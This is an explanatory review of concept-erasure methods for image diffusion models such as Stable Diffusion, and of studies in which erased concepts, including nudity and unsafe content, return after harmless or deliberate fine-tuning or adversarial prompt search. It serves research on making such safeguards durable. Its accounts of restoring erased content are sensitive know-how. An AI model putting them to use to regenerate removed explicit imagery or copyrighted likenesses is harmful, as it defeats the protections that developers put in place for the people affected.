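# Irreversible unlearning for image diffusion models, and why reversible erasure worries people concerned with safety, privacy and copyright

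## How does a diffusion model learn a concept, and how is one erased?

Concept erasure alters a trained image generator so that it stops producing something a prompt could previously make it produce, such as a person's face, a painter's style, a cartoon character or sexual imagery. It is a form of machine unlearning, which aims to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had been trained without some of its data. Most research on concept erasure concerns diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. The standard test case is Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters (the "weights") and alter them.

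People want concepts erased from diffusion models because developers trained the models on billions of captioned images from the web, including copyrighted art, personal photographs and pornography. Researchers have found that an erased concept can return when someone trains the model further, so they are looking for "irreversible" unlearning methods, whose effect survives such training.

Deleting the unwanted images and retraining from scratch takes a great deal of computation and can still leave a model that produces such images. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to exclude explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. In the paper's comparison on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate images, a nudity detector flagged exposed body parts in 796 images from the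 older version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a reduction of about half.

### Noise, prediction and guidance

Training begins with an image $x_0$ and its caption $c$. The training program draws random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, picks a step $t$ between 1 and $T$, and mixes the two. In the notation that Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, the noised image is

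$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The developer fixes the numbers $\bar\alpha_t$ in advance. They fall as $t$ rises, so a small $t$ leaves the picture nearly intact and the largest leaves almost pure noise. The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$ with $\theta$ for its weights, receives the noised image, the caption and the step number, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

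$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,c,t,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

The training loss is the expected squared difference between the true noise and the network's prediction, given the noised image and the prompt. Stable Diffusion applies the same procedure to a compressed version of the image, called a latent, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise a little at a time.

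Many training captions contain Van Gogh's name, though nothing in this loss refers to him. On those images, the network lowers its error by predicting noise differently when the name is present, so that denoising leaves his thick, swirling brushwork. A concept in a diffusion model is therefore, for practical purposes, a systematic difference between the model's predictions with certain words and its predictions without them.

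Image generators exploit that difference directly through a technique called classifier-free guidance. During training the program sometimes swaps the caption for an empty string, which teaches the same network to predict noise with a prompt and without one. At generation time it computes both predictions and exaggerates the gap between them:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right],\qquad \alpha>1 .$$

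The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt pushes the image, and the guidance scale $\alpha$ sets how strongly. Many erasure methods reverse, shrink or redirect this term.

The prompt influences the image through the network's cross-attention layers. A separate text encoder first converts each piece of the prompt into a vector, called its embedding. In each cross-attention layer, two matrices multiply a text embedding $c$ to give a key $k=W_kc$ and a value $v=W_vc$, as *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) explains. The image features supply a query $q$. The layer compares queries with keys to produce an attention map, proportional to $\mathrm{softmax}(qk^{\top})$, which represents how relevant each word is to each region of the picture. It then passes on the values, weighted by this map. The keys therefore determine where a word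 affects the picture, and the values determine what it contributes. Because $W_k$ and $W_v$ are plain matrices that process little besides the text, they have become the most popular place to edit a model when erasing a concept.

### Filters against changes to the weights

A developer who wants to block a concept could filter the model's output without changing the model. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that returned a black image whenever it detected an unsafe one. A related approach, Safe Latent Diffusion, steers each generation away from unwanted content while the image is forming. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) judge both approaches effective as long as users reach the model only through a company's interface, because the company runs the code.

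With an open-weight model, the user runs the code and can delete both the filter and the steering step. The filter is a separate program that receives a finished image, and the steering step is a few extra lines in the generation loop. Without them the generator works exactly as before, because neither changes its weights. Developers therefore turned to changing the weights themselves, which leaves no separate component to delete and carries over to every copy of the model. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues claimed that their erasure was permanent and that users could not circumvent it even with full access to the weights. Deleting code does not reverse the erasure, but later studies of further training have undermined the claim of permanence.

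The usual way to change a model's weights is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. This takes a tiny fraction of the resources needed for the original training, including when someone later fine-tunes the edited model for their own purposes.

### A forget term and a retain term

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, write the general objective as a sum:

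$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta;D_{\text{forget}})+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;D_{\text{retain}}).$$

The forget set $D_{\text{forget}}$ holds the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set $D_{\text{retain}}$ holds data on which the model must keep working. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the forget and retain terms. The retain term is often the ordinary diffusion loss on harmless images, and methods differ mainly in the forget term.

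The ideal for comparison is the never-trained baseline, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu et al., 2023) treats this baseline as the gold standard but notes that such retraining is seldom practical for large diffusion models. A right-to-deletion request may name particular photographs, but the model learns a concept such as "nudity" or "the style of Van Gogh" from a large and unknown part of the training data, so nobody can list the forget set exactly. Many concept erasers work from a short text description instead.

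The crudest forget term is gradient ascent. Training normally lowers the loss, but gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, so the network becomes bad at denoising the unwanted images. The error has no upper limit, and the damage spreads to other images. Fan and colleagues tried using it to remove "airplane" from a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. Image quality also fell for cars, birds, horses and trucks. When they instead fine-tuned the model on the other classes, it kept producing airplanes. The retrained model behaved as desired, producing unrelated images for "airplane" and good ones for everything else. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) found the same problem with Stable Diffusion in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They raised the loss on a target such as Grumpy Cat, a famous internet cat, while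 penalising large changes to the weights, and closely related concepts deteriorated.

### Redirecting the prediction

Most methods therefore give the network a definite substitute to predict when the unwanted prompt arrives. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, builds the substitute out of guidance with the sign reversed. Its starting point is a statement about probabilities. Let $\theta^*$ be the original weights and $c$ the concept. The edited model should make an image less likely the more strongly the original would recognise $c$ in it:

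$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}} .$$

Taking the gradient of the logarithm, and using Bayes' rule to rewrite $P(c\mid x)$, turns this into a target for the noise prediction:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;(1+\eta)\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t).$$

This equals the original model's prediction without a prompt, minus $\eta$ times the bracket from the guidance formula, so $\eta$ sets how strongly the prediction is pushed away from the concept. The edited network learns to move away from the concept when given its name. The published objective has no separate term for preserving everything else, so that protection comes from the choice of which weights to train.

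To erase the concept "Van Gogh", the program has the model being edited start generating a picture from that phrase and stop partway, leaving a partly denoised image. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the phrase and once without. The program combines the two predictions using the formula above and adjusts the trainable weights to bring the edited model's prediction for "Van Gogh" closer to the result. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 updates, one image at a time, and needed no paintings.

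They tested two choices of weights. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the rest of the denoising network (a U-Net). ESD-x removed Van Gogh's style when a prompt named him and hardly changed other painters' styles. ESD-u also removed traces of his style from the work of many other artists. They therefore recommended ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for nudity, which can appear when no word in the prompt asks for it.

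The second recommendation is open to doubt. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, generated 5,000 images from prompts that paired a country's name with the word "body". The original Stable Diffusion produced nudity in 74% of them. A strong setting of ESD-u reduced that to 43%, and ESD-x reduced it to 14%. The prompts differ from those in the original study, so both results can be correct, but neither version is reliably better at removing nudity.

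Kim and colleagues' own method, safe self-distillation (SDD), uses a simpler target. It trains the model's prediction for the concept to match its prediction with no prompt, so the bracket in the guidance formula shrinks towards zero and the word stops having an effect. The developer keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights are a slow moving average of the trained copy's, because the averaging limits damage to other abilities. On the "body" prompts, SDD cut nudity to under 2%. When Kim and colleagues removed twenty harmful concepts together, the figure was 13%, against 47% for ESD-x. They attribute ESD's weakness there to the negative directions for different concepts cancelling out.

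Concept ablation, from Kumari and colleagues, replaces the target with an anchor concept that the developer chooses, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat or "painting" for a Van Gogh painting. This is a less crude replacement than an empty prompt. One version of the method trains the network's prediction for "a cute little Grumpy Cat" to equal its prediction for "a cute little cat". Another pairs the Grumpy Cat prompt with generated pictures of random cats and trains on them with the ordinary diffusion loss. The first version converged faster and did less harm to neighbouring concepts. Both versions add the ordinary loss on the anchor itself, because "Grumpy Cat" contains "cat" and the training could otherwise spoil cats in general. The procedure took about five minutes per concept.

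Kim and colleagues object that an anchor is not always available. A cat can replace Grumpy Cat, but it is unclear what should replace "violence". The objection is strong for safety but much weaker for copyright, where there is usually a broader category to use.

SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, instead limits which weights change. Fan and colleagues use gradients to find the weights that most affect the forget set, and they change only those. The update can be as simple as training the network on the forget set with randomly assigned labels, a method that over-forgot in the CIFAR-10 test when used on its own. They report nearly 100% success in stopping harmful images, ahead of ESD. In image classification, a separate and easier task, SalUn came within 0.2% of retraining when the forget set was a random sample of CIFAR-10.

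### Solving for the new weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, dispenses with training. Because $W_k$ and $W_v$ are linear, one can write down what they should output and solve for the matrix that comes closest. Let $E$ be the set of concepts to erase, $P$ the set to preserve, and $W^{\text{old}}$ the original matrix. UCE minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\left\|Wc_i-v_i^*\right\|_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\left\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\right\|_2^2 ,$$

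a forget term and a retain term in miniature. The exact solution is

$$W=\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

For Van Gogh, $c_i$ is the embedding of his name, and the target $v_i^*=W^{\text{old}}c_*$ is the old matrix's output for a generic word such as "art". The developer puts other artists in $P$, solves the equation for the key and value matrices of each cross-attention layer, and overwrites the old ones. The edit takes less than a minute, and afterwards "Van Gogh" sends roughly the same signal into the image as "art".

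It also scales, up to a point. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues erased growing numbers of artists and calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. The FID was 14.5 for the original model, 15.1 with 100 artists erased, and 72.4 with 500 erased. With 500 erased, the images also no longer matched their prompts.

ESD-x and UCE have similar effects and edit nearly the same small part of the model. ESD-x adjusts the cross-attention layers in many small steps, while UCE replaces two matrices in each of them at once. Neither changes the text encoder, the decoder or the rest of the U-Net, including the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues found, using pictures of cars, that self-attention layers contribute to a car's features whether or not the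 prompt contains the word "car". If styles behave as cars do, the model may well keep its ability to render Van Gogh's brushwork after either edit and lose only the link between that ability and his name.

Yuan and colleagues divide erasers into "filter-based" and "finetuning-based" methods. They call UCE filter-based because it changes how the network handles the prompt. That term can mislead, since UCE writes its change into the weights, and deleting code does not undo it.

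### Hybrids and adapters

By 2024 researchers were combining these techniques. MACE, short for mass concept erasure, aims to erase up to 100 concepts at a time. Lu and colleagues found that earlier methods were typically limited to fewer than five. MACE also targets traces of a concept that single-word edits miss. The text encoder mixes information between words, so traces of "puppy" end up in the embeddings of its neighbours. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy.

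MACE begins with a closed-form edit much like UCE's, but applies it to the words around the concept's name. In a prompt about an airplane, those words take on the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had been about the sky. MACE then trains a small module for each concept to suppress attention to the concept's own name. It trains each module on eight generated pictures, using an automatic tool to mark where the concept appears in each one. The training concentrates on later stages of denoising, when a vague face turns into a particular person, so that erasing Bill Clinton does not affect other people called Bill. A final closed-form step merges all the modules into a single set of weights.

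The small modules are examples of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that matters throughout this subject. LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a correction to it:

$$\hat W=W+BD .$$

If $W$ has $d_{\text{in}}$ rows and $d_{\text{out}}$ columns, $B$ is $d_{\text{in}}\times r$ and $D$ is $r\times d_{\text{out}}$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than either dimension. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, the developer trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The developer can distribute the correction as a separate file or, as MACE does, add it to $W$ permanently.

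Receler (reliable concept erasing via lightweight erasers) also trains a small added module. According to the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), this adapter learns from ESD's objective, with an extra mask-based penalty that confines the effect to the target concept. It also trains against adversarial prompts, which are optimised to bring the concept back, as *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes. Unlike a direct edit, an adapter that remains a separate part of an open-weight model is something a user can remove, just like a filter. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) leaves detachable modules out of its comparisons for this reason.

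### The older methods in 2026

Apart from refinements, all of these methods date from 2023 and early 2024, and several are now used mainly as baselines, the methods that new ones have to beat. Chatthee and colleagues compare their method with ESD, concept ablation, UCE and MACE, among others. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD, concept ablation, UCE and RECE. RECE is a successor to UCE that repeatedly searches for embeddings that still evoke the concept and edits those too. *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds a new method on UCE's equation, solving it iteratively so that the edited matrices contain many zeros.

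Results reported for the same erasure method are not always comparable. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* runs ESD for 200 updates per concept, compared with 1,000 in the original ESD paper, and at ten times the original learning rate. ESD's weak or strong results may partly reflect such settings.

The baselines are now weak defences, even without any further training of the model. Chatthee and colleagues erased nudity with each method and then ran UnlearnDiff, an automated search for prompts that bring the concept back. The search succeeded 92% of the time against ESD, UCE and MACE, and 88% against concept ablation. It succeeded only 8% of the time against STEREO, a newer method designed to withstand such searches, but STEREO also made the model's other images much worse.

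The models have changed too. Most of the evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses a U-Net to predict noise. Newer generators such as FLUX, from Black Forest Labs, replace the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. They train it by flow matching, so it predicts a velocity, the direction in which a noisy image should move to become a clean one. ESD's formula is written for noise, and *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that the method is fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, another flow-matching model. Others have since adapted ESD to flow matching, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of its loss that applies negative guidance to velocities, together with a term that suppresses attention to the concept's name.

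Closed-form editing is in principle easier to transfer to other architectures, since *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) finds that UCE can be applied to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections. The same paper finds that MACE can't be applied to autoregressive generators, because they build an image piece by piece and lack the denoising schedule that MACE relies on. To use MACE on diffusion transformers, *Mosaic* (2026) had to apply its merging step to the transformer's linear weights.

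It is less clear how well the transplanted methods work. In a preliminary test on FLUX, Chatthee and colleagues erased Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse. After UCE, a classifier still detected the target in 33% of images, and Mickey Mouse in particular still appeared. ESD reduced detection to zero but distorted related concepts such as Donald Duck, and it did more than five times as much damage as UCE by their measure of drift from the original model. Three concepts are too few to rank the two methods, and the researchers who tested them had developed a rival method. Most of what researchers know about erasure and its reversal still comes from older versions of Stable Diffusion.

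## How often does further training bring an erased concept back?

People who download an open-weight image generator often fine-tune it to add a face, a product or a drawing style. If the developer erased a concept before release, this training can unintentionally bring the concept back, even though none of the new images show it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues call this "concept resurgence" in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), and it can affect any honest user of an erased model. The wider term "relearning" also covers training meant to restore the concept, which matters to developers worried about misuse.

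### Harmless training after seven kinds of erasure

Suriyakumar and colleagues at MIT first posted their study in October 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, SDD, UCE, MACE, SalUn, EraseDiff and SHS (Scissorhands). EraseDiff treats erasure as a pair of nested optimisation problems, and SHS works much like SalUn. After applying each method, they fine-tuned the edited model for 1,000 steps on random images of the same general kind as the erased concept, leaving out the concept itself.

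In the celebrity task, they erased 100 famous people at once, then fine-tuned the model on 250 generated pictures of ten others, including Amy Winehouse, George Takei and Jimmy Carter. They prompted the fine-tuned model for portraits of the erased people and ran the results through a face classifier, the GIPHY Celebrity Detector. The score is the share of images in which the detector's top guess is the person named in the prompt. The detector correctly identifies more than 99% of the original model's celebrity images, so a score near 1 means the model has almost completely regained the ability to depict the erased people.

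For copyright, they erased Iron Man and fine-tuned on other characters, such as Gandalf, Simba and SpongeBob. They gave each output to Molmo, an open model that answers questions about images, and asked whether Iron Man was in the picture and who it showed. They counted Iron Man as having returned if Molmo answered "yes" to the first question or named him in the second.

In the object task, they erased cars, ships and birds together and fine-tuned on things like trout, roses and lobsters. They classified the outputs with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text.

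The unsafe-content task covered hate, self-harm, violence and harassment. Its prompts came from I2P, a public collection that tends to elicit inappropriate images. The researchers tested on prompts that had produced a flagged image at least 70% of the time and fine-tuned on prompts that had never produced one. The score is the share of outputs flagged by Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images.

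All four scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the averages before and after fine-tuning were:

| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.000 → 0.355 | no score |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.000 → 0.367 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
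| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.000 → 0.133 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.100 → 0.267 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

SDD has no score for unsafe content because the erasure left the model unable to generate any images. Harmless training raised the score by at least 0.1 in 19 of the remaining 27 combinations of method and task.

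EraseDiff is the clearest example. Before fine-tuning, the detector recognised none of the 100 erased celebrities in the model's images, so a developer who checked the model before release would have seen nothing wrong. After the model was fine-tuned on pictures of ten other people, the detector recognised the erased celebrities in 69% of images. Those pictures can't have taught the model what the erased celebrities look like, so it must have used information that EraseDiff left in the weights.

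Some of the small increases are weak evidence of durability, because the method had hardly erased anything. SalUn still scored 0.831 on objects before any fine-tuning, with a very wide spread between runs. UCE's score on unsafe content barely changed, but it started at 0.649. The researchers had picked prompts that yield a flagged image at least 70% of the time, so UCE had removed little of the unsafe content. Its results on celebrities and objects are much more impressive, since those scores began near zero and stayed there.

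Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned the other models with LoRA. When LoRA brought nothing back in a UCE model, they used a harsher test and trained all of its weights. The celebrity score still reached only 0.004, which they attribute to the way UCE maps a name directly onto a broader category.

MACE prevented resurgence less well than UCE but better than most other methods. According to the paper's text, resurgence for MACE was modest on all four tasks, although the object score fell slightly, from 0.045 to 0.033. Resurgence was considerable for celebrities, with the erased people recognisable in 4% of images before fine-tuning and 39% after.

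Iron Man returned less often than the celebrities did. The researchers tested him with only five prompts, and the margins of error are wide (0.100 ± 0.067 for ESD, for example). They also erased only one character, because none of the methods could remove more without badly damaging the characters that were supposed to remain. The test shows that a copyrighted character can come back, but it gives only a rough idea of how often.

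The experiment tested only ESD, SDD and UCE on Stable Diffusion 2.1. This newer version of the model was not generally safer. ESD's celebrity score rose from 0.291 to 0.929, and its unsafe-content score rose from 0.155 to 0.780. UCE's celebrity score again stayed at 0.004, while its unsafe-content score rose from 0.652 to 0.715. ESD's Iron Man score stayed at zero, and SDD's rose from zero to 0.167.

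### Erased objects under unrelated prompts

An erased object can also appear in response to a prompt for something else. In one example, the researchers used MACE to erase cars and then fine-tuned the model on other objects. When they prompted it for "a photo of an airplane", it generated a car. They call this incidental concept resurgence.

One test of how often fine-tuning brings back erased objects used 2,000 prompts for objects that the model was supposed to keep. It measured how often an erased object appeared after fine-tuning but had not appeared before. The highest rate was 0.77%, or about 15 images in 2,000, for SDD with five objects erased. MACE's rate was 0.30% with three objects erased and 0.40% with five. The corresponding rates were 0.37% and 0.03% for UCE, and 0.02% and zero for ESD. EraseDiff, SHS and SalUn had no cases.

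These rates are low and uncertain. The margin of error on MACE's 0.30% is as large as the figure, and at this level a classifier's mistakes could account for some cases. The ranking of methods is still informative because it differs so much from the ranking for direct prompts. EraseDiff and SHS models generated erased objects almost every time the prompt named them, but never unprompted. A UCE model occasionally generated them unprompted, though it almost never did when the prompt named them.

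Blocking certain words in prompts would not catch these images, because the prompts contain nothing suspicious. At a rate of 0.4%, a service that generates a million images a day would produce 4,000 of them. That would be a nuisance if the images showed cars, but a serious problem if they were explicit. The experiment covered only objects, however, and the rate may be quite different for other concepts.

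### How much erasing, and how little training

ESD's very high celebrity score of 0.950 partly reflects how many celebrities were erased. Suriyakumar and colleagues varied the number of erased concepts, from one object to five and up to 100 celebrities, and resurgence with ESD increased sharply as the number grew. A developer who uses ESD to remove a single person should therefore expect less resurgence than that score suggests. The number of erased concepts made no noticeable difference for the other six methods.

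In tests that erased a single celebrity or a single character, letting ESD edit all the weights instead of just the cross-attention layers reduced resurgence only marginally. Changing more of the model was therefore not enough to make the erasure last.

Erased concepts can return after far fewer than 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. After MACE had erased ten celebrities from a model, the researchers fine-tuned it for 20 steps on the 250 pictures of other people. The detector then recognised the erased celebrities in 12% of images. With 1,000 steps on 50 pictures, the figure was 16%. Using more pictures or more steps raised the figure. Small personal fine-tuning projects fall well within this range of pictures and steps.

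Suriyakumar and colleagues call their fine-tuning images "unrelated", but the images only excluded the erased concept and still belonged to the same category. They used images of other celebrities after erasing celebrities, and cartoon characters after erasing film heroes. Fine-tuning on images from a different category, such as photographs of furniture, may give a different result.

### Training on neighbouring concepts

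In *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025), George, Dasaraju and colleagues varied how closely the new images were related to the erased concept. For a model with "golf ball" erased, they used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to list ten other concepts from most to least similar. The list runs from golf clubs and golf tees, through tennis balls and Frisbees, to yoga mats and piano keyboards. The list for Van Gogh runs from closely related painting styles to Cubism and Surrealism.

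The researchers generated 50 training images for each concept with Stable Diffusion 3. Pictures of golf clubs may also show golf balls, so they instructed the generator to leave balls out and used a classifier to discard any image that still had one. These steps make it unlikely that stray golf balls in the training images caused the erased concept to return.

George and colleagues then fine-tuned each erased version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one concept after another, with eight passes through each set of images. For golf balls and Van Gogh, they generated 100 images from 20 prompts and used a trained classifier to detect the erased concept. The results below give the share of images in which they detected the concept in the original model, and in the erased version before and after fine-tuning on all ten concepts. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

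| Erased concept | Original model | ESD | UCE | MACE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 0.98 | 0.00 → 0.54 | 0.01 → 0.11 | 0.00 → 0.15 | 0.00 → 0.04 |
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.18 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.05 | 0.28 → 0.49 | 0.00 → 0.22 |
| Pikachu | 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.39 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.24 | – |
| Van Gogh's style | 0.98 | 0.08 → 0.44 | 0.31 → 0.53 | – | 0.00 → 0.13 |
| Brad Pitt | 0.68 | 0.03 → 0.54 | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.04 → 0.33 | – |
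| Nudity | 0.95 | 0.24 → 0.73 | – | 0.16 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.61 |

ESD again fails badly, and UCE again does well on objects and characters. Receler has the lowest scores for golf balls and Van Gogh. SalUn's score rose from 0.00 to 0.46 on golf balls and from 0.15 to 0.70 on Van Gogh. With 100 images per test, a difference of 0.10 between two methods may be due to chance, but many of these changes are far larger.

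Two other methods in the study often failed to erase the concept in the first place, so they can't show resurgence in any useful sense. Before fine-tuning, concept ablation left golf balls in 63% of images and Van Gogh's style in 96%. SPM, which like UCE redirects the target to a more general concept, left his style in 73%.

The experiment doesn't show how much the subject of the new images matters. George and colleagues describe the training order inconsistently, as from least to most similar to the erased concept in one place and the reverse in another. For golf balls, ESD's score was 0.34 after four concepts, 0.53 after seven and 0.54 after ten. If the closest concepts came first, golf clubs and tees caused most of the recovery, and the distant concepts added little. If the most distant came first, training on yoga mats and piano keyboards was enough to bring golf balls back. The amount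 of training also grew with each concept, so its effect can't be separated from that of the subject.

Similarity of subject may be the wrong thing to measure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that forgotten content returns to language models mainly when the new text has a similar sentence structure, and that a shared topic matters less. Images have no direct equivalent of sentence structure, but the finding is a reason not to assume that training on a distant subject is safe.

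The nudity results are the most worrying in the study and the hardest to interpret. After erasure with MACE, the share of images with nudity rose from 16% to 68% once the model had trained on four concepts, and with Receler it rose from zero to 53%. The paper's supplement lists the fine-tuning concepts for golf balls and Van Gogh but not for nudity. Those concepts could include swimwear or figure drawing, and pictures of these would come much closer to showing nudity than pictures of tennis balls come to showing golf balls.

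George and colleagues count a concept as revived only if the classifier detects it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, comes within 0.02 of the original model's. By that rule, nudity never revived after erasure with MACE, even though 70% of the images contained it, because the CLIP score reached only 0.23, against 0.32 for the original model. For safety, the classifier's result matters more, because an explicit image is still explicit when it matches its prompt poorly.

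### Training aimed at the erased concept

Harmless fine-tuning may fail to revive a concept that is still in the model, so Liu and Zhang tried to bring concepts back on purpose in *Erased or Dormant?* (2025). They erased ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE, then fine-tuned towards the erased concept in two ways. One was DreamBooth, a common technique for teaching a generator a particular subject from a few pictures. The other reversed the direction of ESD's training target.

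On average, an image classifier recognised the ten objects in 75% of the original model's pictures. ESD reduced this to 0.5%, but reversed ESD training brought it back to 77% and DreamBooth brought it to 47%. UCE reduced the average to 11%, after which reversed training raised it to 49% and DreamBooth to 58%. The paper's text gives 59% for reversed training after UCE, but its scores for the individual objects average 49%.

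UCE's resistance to accidental return therefore doesn't stop someone from restoring a concept on purpose. Liu and Zhang timed the restoration of one object, a cassette player, at less than seven minutes on a single graphics card.

The averages combine very different results for individual objects. After UCE, reversed ESD training raised recognition of French horns from 2.5% to 99%, but recognition of tench, a kind of fish, rose from zero to only 4.5%. With DreamBooth, recognition of chain saws rose from zero to 98.5%, well above the original model's 77%, while recognition of golf balls fell from 68.5% to 15%. This kind of training can therefore also make a model worse at drawing something it could still draw.

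Liu and Zhang conclude that ESD and UCE suppress concepts without eliminating them. The DreamBooth results only weakly support this, because a model can learn about chain saws from the pictures even if it had never been trained on them before. A better test would give the same pictures to a model never trained on chain saws and check whether it learns more slowly. The results for painters' styles have the same weakness. After ESD, DreamBooth produced an average similarity score of 0.666 between images and style descriptions, three times the original model's 0.219. A score that far above the original probably reflects new learning as well as what the model retained.

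Reversed ESD training is better evidence because it uses a generator's own predictions about the concept. Liu and Zhang describe these predictions as signals within the erased model, but it is unclear from their formula whether they come from that model or the original. If they come from the original, the training could be copying the lost ability back. The experiments on harmless fine-tuning avoid this problem because their training images exclude the concept and the training doesn't target it.

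### Why the results differ

ESD is the only method that failed by a wide margin in all three studies. Their results for UCE, MACE and unsafe content conflict, and much of the conflict probably comes from differences in how the researchers set up and scored their tests.

For UCE, Suriyakumar and colleagues found almost no return of celebrities, while George and colleagues saw detections of Brad Pitt rise from 4% to 24%. Suriyakumar and colleagues used the GIPHY detector, which is right about more than 99% of the original model's celebrity portraits, whereas George and colleagues used a detector that recognised Brad Pitt in only 68% of the original model's images. George and colleagues also trained on twice as many pictures, which they made with a newer generator. Neither study isolates these factors, so the cause of the gap is unknown.

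UCE's result for Van Gogh may have a simpler explanation. Before any fine-tuning, 31% of images still showed his style. The test prompts name him, but they also describe his style with phrases like "swirling clouds", "sunflowers in a rustic vase" and "starry night". UCE changes how the model responds to his name, but perhaps not how it responds to those descriptions. The celebrity prompts contain little besides the name, which makes celebrities easier to erase with UCE.

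The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method. After erasing golf balls with UCE, and before any further training, George and colleagues detected them in 1% of images, while Liu and Zhang detected them in 68.5%. George and colleagues had redirected "golf ball" to "outdoor activity", and a different replacement, different prompts or a different classifier could each contribute to the gap. Claims about UCE's durability therefore need to specify the version of UCE.

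MACE looks fairly stable on unsafe content in Suriyakumar and colleagues' study, where its score rose from 0.275 to 0.319, and very unstable in George and colleagues' study, where it rose from 0.16 to 0.70. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased hate, self-harm, violence and harassment, then fine-tuned on images from prompts with no record of inappropriate output. George and colleagues erased nudity, which may be easier to revive than violence, or their training images may have been closer to what they had erased.

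The number of erased concepts explains some of the variation in ESD's scores. ESD scored 0.950 after erasing 100 celebrities and 0.54 after erasing only golf balls, which fits the finding that it becomes more fragile as more concepts are erased. Dogs are an exception, since they returned completely even when ESD had erased nothing else. Dogs are far more common in pictures than golf balls, and the fine-tuning concepts for "dog" may have included other animals, but the study did not test either explanation.

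None of these experiments measured what happens in ordinary use. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on academic benchmarks and artificial settings, and that real models may go through many rounds of fine-tuning and erasure. Repeated rounds could make resurgence worse. The studies also tested methods that were not designed to withstand further training. Newer work, such as that of Yuan and colleagues, aims to develop methods that do.

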